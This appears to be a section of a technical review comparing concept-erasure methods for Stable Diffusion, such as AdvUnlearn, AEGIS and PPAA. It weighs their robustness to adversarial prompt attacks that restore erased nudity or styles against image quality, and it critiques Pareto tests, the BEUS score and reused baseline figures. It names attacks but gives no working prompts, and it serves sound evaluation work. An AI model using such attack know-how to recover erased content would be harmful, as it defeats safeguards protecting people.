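### Curves for competing methods

A fair comparison of two methods would compare their curves. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, published such a plot. Their method, PPAA, tunes the key and value matrices in cross-attention. With $p_e$ for the embedding of the erased concept, $W_0$ for an original matrix and $W$ for the tuned one, the "push" loss is

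$$\max\big(\cos(Wp_e,\,W_0p_e) - m_{\text{push}},\;0\big).$$

The loss reaches zero once the new vector has turned 60 degrees from the old one at $m_{\text{push}} = 0.5$, or 90 degrees at $m_{\text{push}} = 0$. A second loss, the "pull", makes the vector keep at least 40% of its original similarity to a generic concept, such as "person" when the erased concept is Barack Obama.

Chatthee and colleagues trace their curve by varying $m_{\text{push}}$ and keeping the other settings fixed. They also vary the strength of each baseline that has a suitable parameter. On the resulting plots, they describe PPAA as Pareto-optimal for celebrities, painters' styles and intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse. For nudity, they rate it about equal to DUO, a method that trains on preferences between images.

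These curves plot erasure against preservation and do not measure robustness under attack. A classifier measures erasure by checking whether the concept still appears when a prompt names it directly. CMMD measures preservation by comparing the erased model's images with the base model's. Chatthee's group prefers CMMD to FID because it agrees better with human judgement and gives more stable estimates. They ran the attacks UnlearnDiffAtk and CCE separately, and only for nudity. STEREO, one of their baselines, trades some utility for resistance to CCE, but the curves do not show that resistance.

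The preservation axis also has two versions. One uses 5,000 COCO captions, and the other uses 50 celebrities or 50 painting styles related to the erased concept. Chatthee and colleagues found that existing methods can preserve COCO pictures while still damaging pictures of closely related concepts, such as Will Smith when the erased concept is Barack Obama. A method could therefore be on the trade-off curve in one version but not the other.

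Some of the setup may favour PPAA. It used two settings chosen on separate validation data, whereas the baselines used their recommended settings. Baselines that normally train on a list of concepts to preserve received only the generic concept. This kept the test concepts out of their training, but it also removed part of their protection for utility.

### The Pareto test on nine nudity results

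Most comparisons of robust methods have only single points, and the usual way to judge them is the Pareto test. Zhang and colleagues provide nine nudity results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, counting the base model:

| Model | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 97.89% | 16.86 | 0.308 |
| SPM | 91.55% | 17.48 | 0.310 |
| UCE | 79.58% | 17.10 | 0.309 |
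| ESD | 73.24% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| SalUn | 11.27% | 33.62 | 0.287 |
| ScissorHands | 7.04% | 128.53 | 0.235 |
| EraseDiff | 2.11% | 233.31 | 0.180 |

On ASR and FID, every model except SPM is on the Pareto front. UCE scores lower than SPM on both, but their FIDs differ by only 0.38, so SPM's exclusion is uncertain. On ASR and CLIP score, only Forget-Me-Not is off the front. When all three measures are considered together, every model is on the front.

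The test therefore excludes almost no models here, and it accepts two that produce similar images regardless of the prompt. The models with the lowest ASR and the lowest FID are always on the front, even if the first produces bad images and the second is easy to attack.

A place on this front means little, because eight of the nine models are on it when compared by ASR and FID, and all nine are when a third measure is added. If the measures were unrelated, the expected number would be $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac19$, or about 2.8, with two measures and about 4.8 with three. The actual numbers are higher because almost every model in the table with a lower ASR than another also has worse utility scores.

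A stricter test asks whether a model would be the best choice at some fixed exchange rate between the two measures. For a rate $k$, the best model is the one with the lowest value of

$$\text{FID} + k\cdot\text{ASR},$$

with ASR in percentage points. Only five of the nine models are ever best:

| FID points worth accepting to lower ASR by one point | Best model |
|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Base model |
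| 0.02 to 0.04 | UCE |
| 0.04 to 1.4 | AdvUnlearn |
| 1.4 to 21.8 | SalUn |
| Above 21.8 | EraseDiff |

AdvUnlearn is the best choice over a wide range of plausible trade-off rates between FID and attack success. EraseDiff, which badly degrades the model, is better only for a developer who would let FID rise by more than 21.8 to prevent one more attack in a hundred. The test doesn't settle what the rate should be.

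The front also depends on which models are compared. Adding the nudity result for AEGIS (ASR 8.45%, FID 17.43) takes three usable models, ESD, AdvUnlearn and SalUn, off the front. ScissorHands and EraseDiff stay on it, despite their ruined image quality, because their ASRs are even lower.

The Pareto test is more informative on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where Li and colleagues compared the base model with eight erased models, none of which had collapsed. For nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk, only three of the nine models are on the front: the base model, AGE (ASR 85.92%, FID 16.26) and AEGIS (ASR 26.76%, FID 17.08). Adding CLIP score doesn't change this. This is a much stronger result for AEGIS than being on a front that includes nearly every model, although it comes from AEGIS's own developers.

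### A baseline row that combines two models

A comparison within one paper can still contain figures from another. The AEGIS paper's main nudity table has a row for AdvUnlearn, and Li and colleagues write that all their baselines operate on the U-Net. The row agrees with different parts of the original AdvUnlearn results:

| Source | Trained weights | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
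| Zhang and colleagues | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| Li and colleagues | U-Net, as described | 64.79% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

The row's ASR matches that of the U-Net version, while its FID and CLIP score match those of the text-encoder version. No model in the original paper has this combination of scores. These matches alone are not enough to determine how the row was produced.

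AEGIS has better scores on nudity than both the U-Net and text-encoder versions of AdvUnlearn, so it still leads after the comparison is corrected, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the version. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 56 points lower than the U-Net version's but only 13 points lower than the text-encoder version's.

The same row also affects the explanation of why AEGIS works. To measure the benefit of the gradient correction, Li's group compared AdvUnlearn with a version of AEGIS that lacks the optimised target. They credit the correction with improving FID by 1.8 and CLIP score by 0.015. Measured against the original U-Net FID of 19.88, the FID improvement would be 2.34. The CLIP score improvement has no clear basis, because the original paper gives no CLIP score for the U-Net version.

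The two papers also share 34 results for other erasure methods on version 1.4, across nudity, Van Gogh and four kinds of object. All 34 have the same FID to two decimals and the same ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk, and 30 have the same CLIP score. Three of the four exceptions are for Van Gogh, where AEGIS's table has lower CLIP scores for ESD, Forget-Me-Not and Concept Ablation. The fourth is ScissorHands with tench erased, which scores 0.280 in one paper and 0.298 in the other.

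Whatever the reason for the matches, these 34 results count as one set of measurements. If both papers rank these baselines in the same order, the second ranking is therefore not independent evidence for the first.

AdvUnlearn's results for the other concepts do differ between the papers. For example, with Van Gogh erased, the AEGIS paper gives it an ASR of 38% and an FID of 19.42, compared with 2% and 16.96 for the original text-encoder version. If the new figures are for the U-Net, they are a fair test of how well AdvUnlearn's training works there, but a poor guide to the best model it can produce, since its developers recommend training the text encoder.

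### The robustness axis moves too

Corrections for sample size and other settings could make FIDs easier to compare, but ASRs would still come from different tests. Both papers attacked the same five baselines with P4D and got different rates:

| Method | P4D, Zhang and colleagues | P4D, Li and colleagues | UnlearnDiffAtk, both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 97.89% | 99.29% | 97.89% |
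| SPM | 91.55% | 96.45% | 91.55% |
| UCE | 75.35% | 93.62% | 79.58% |
| ESD | 71.27% | 87.94% | 73.24% |
| SalUn | 12.68% | 19.86% | 11.27% |

The order of the methods is the same in both P4D columns, but UCE's rate differs by 18 points and ESD's by almost 17. Against these two methods, P4D does slightly worse than UnlearnDiffAtk in the first paper and much better in the second.

Even a single paper can report two rates for the same method. ESD's ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk is 76.05% in the AEGIS paper's opening experiment and 73.24% in its main table. The difference, about four prompts, is small but larger than the gap between AEGIS and some of its own variants.

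The spread is wider across more papers. Four groups tested AdvUnlearn with nudity erased under the same two attacks:

| Source | FID, base model | FID, AdvUnlearn | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 16.70 | 19.34 | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Ahn and Jung | 16.57 | 18.94 | 19.72% | 6.15% |
| Srivatsan and colleagues | 14.13 | 15.84 | 3.40% | 66.31% |
| Saha and colleagues (PARSE) | 14.23 | 15.82 | 5.42% | 67.68% |

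A plot of ASR under CCE against FID would show AdvUnlearn at four points, with ASRs between 6% and 68%. A line through them would slope downwards like a trade-off curve, with the lowest ASR at a high FID, even though nobody varied AdvUnlearn's strength. The pattern comes from differences between the laboratories' tests, and perhaps between the models they trained or downloaded.

Subtracting the base model's FID makes the utility axis more comparable across papers. AdvUnlearn's FIDs span 3.5 points, but its increases over the base model span only 1 point, from 1.6 to 2.6. ASR has no equally good correction. Dividing AdvUnlearn's 5.42% by the base model's rate under the same attack, 82.15% in the PARSE tests, raises it only to 6.6%, still far from 21.13%.

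The choice of attack can reverse a ranking even when one team runs all the tests. In the PARSE comparison, RECE has a lower ASR than AdvUnlearn under CCE (46.79% against 67.68%) and a better FID, so AdvUnlearn is not on the trade-off curve. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, AdvUnlearn has the lower ASR (5.42% against 54.01%), while RECE still has the better FID, so neither method is better on both measures.

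ASRs from the same attack may not be comparable if its settings differed. Zhang's group let UnlearnDiffAtk add five tokens to each prompt for nudity, but only three for styles and objects. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible additions by tens of thousands. The attack therefore had a much smaller space to search for Van Gogh and churches than for nudity, which may explain some of the gap between their low ASRs and the higher one for nudity.

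A detector then determines whether an attack succeeded. Zhang's group used NudeNet for nudity, a classifier trained on paintings for styles, and an ImageNet classifier for objects. Chatthee's group identified painters from a list of 1,119 artists, and checked for characters and products by asking a vision-language model a yes-or-no question. These tests differ in what counts as the concept reappearing.

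Small detector errors can also add up. Suppose an attack generates an image after each of 40 steps and stops at the first one the detector flags. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless images, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success is

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%.$$

A perfectly erased model would then have an ASR of 33%, compared with 1% if only one image were generated per prompt. The real error rate may be much lower, but the number of attempts would still affect the ASR.

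The number of prompts also limits the comparison. With 142 prompts, an ASR of 21.13% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. SalUn's ASR is 2.8 points higher than AEGIS's, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points if the two tests are independent. A new set of prompts could easily reverse their order on robustness, although the difference in FID is far too large to be noise.

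Ideally, an attack would try every possible prompt. Pham and colleagues came close with a toy model that draws handwritten digits from a prompt of eight numbers. They erased the digit 0 and searched every point on a series of grids for the prompt most likely to bring it back. A grid with five values per number has 390,625 prompts. On every grid, the task vector resisted the worst prompt better than ordinary fine-tuning did. An exhaustive search isn't feasible for Stable Diffusion, so its attack success rates always depend partly on the attacker's skill.

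### Combining both axes in one score

One way to avoid drawing a front is to combine robustness and utility in a single number. Saha and colleagues propose the Balanced Erasure Utility Score, or BEUS, in their PARSE paper. It first turns ASR and FID into scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better:

$$a = 1 - \frac{\text{ASR}}{100}, \qquad f = \frac{1}{1+\log(1+\text{FID})}.$$

BEUS is their harmonic mean, $2af/(a+f)$. Like Receler's combined score, it is meant to be high only when both parts are.

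The logarithm weakens this safeguard, because raising FID from 18 to 233 lowers $f$ only from about 0.25 to 0.15. The table below shows unpublished scores that this report calculated by applying the formula, with natural logarithms, to the nudity results of Zhang and colleagues. The last column replaces $f$ with the base model's FID divided by the erased model's.

| Model | ASR | FID | BEUS | With the FID ratio |
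|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| SalUn | 11.27% | 33.62 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| ScissorHands | 7.04% | 128.53 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| EraseDiff | 2.11% | 233.31 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| ESD | 73.24% | 18.18 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| UCE | 79.58% | 17.10 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| SPM | 91.55% | 17.48 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 97.89% | 16.86 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Base model | 100% | 16.70 | 0 | 0 |

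BEUS reasonably ranks AdvUnlearn first, but it also ranks EraseDiff and ScissorHands above ESD. Under BEUS, a model that no attack ever defeated would score higher than ESD with any FID up to about 295, even though ESD, while a weak defence, can still generate a dog when prompted for one.

The ranking also depends on the base of the logarithm, which the formula doesn't specify. That choice shouldn't determine whether a ruined model ranks above a working one. EraseDiff's lead over ESD grows to 0.46 against 0.33 with base 10, but ESD leads by 0.22 to 0.20 with base 2.

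The problems with comparing FIDs also affect BEUS. RECE's ASR of 65.49% and its FID of 2.82, measured against the base model's images, give a score of 0.38, level with AdvUnlearn. With the same ASR but the FID of 14.91 from the PARSE tests, RECE's score falls to 0.30.

The FID ratio in the last column corrects the worst of this problem by scoring both ruined models well below ESD. It still scores ScissorHands above SPM, which does little damage to the model but also provides little protection. Neither version of the score includes prompt fidelity or damage to related concepts.

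### Which comparisons are sound

Comparisons are safest within a single paper where every baseline was rerun under the same protocol. Utility comparisons need the same captions, starting noise, number of images and scoring software, while robustness comparisons need the same prompts, attack settings and detector. AdvUnlearn's comparison of four nudity retain sets is a good example, because only the list of prompts changed between the models.

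Rerunning a baseline doesn't make a comparison reliable if the new version works badly. For example, EraseDiff's nudity results conflict, and comparisons with it mean little until someone explains why. A team can guard against this by reproducing the developers' own result, then reporting it next to the new one. It should also state which part of the model it trained, since AdvUnlearn's two versions, which train different parts, differ by 44 points in ASR.

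The comparison is better still if each method is tested at several erasure strengths. FIDs can then be compared at the same ASR, or ASRs at the same FID, regardless of which settings the methods' developers chose. If two curves cross, neither method is better overall, and the choice depends on the desired level of robustness.

Across papers, the direction of a difference is more reliable than its size. AdvUnlearn has a lower CLIP score than ESD in the tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Ahn and Jung, although the two groups' scores differ in overall level. This agreement is useful evidence because the groups took their measurements separately. The AEGIS paper gives the same ranking but adds no further evidence, because its nudity CLIP scores for both methods are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues.
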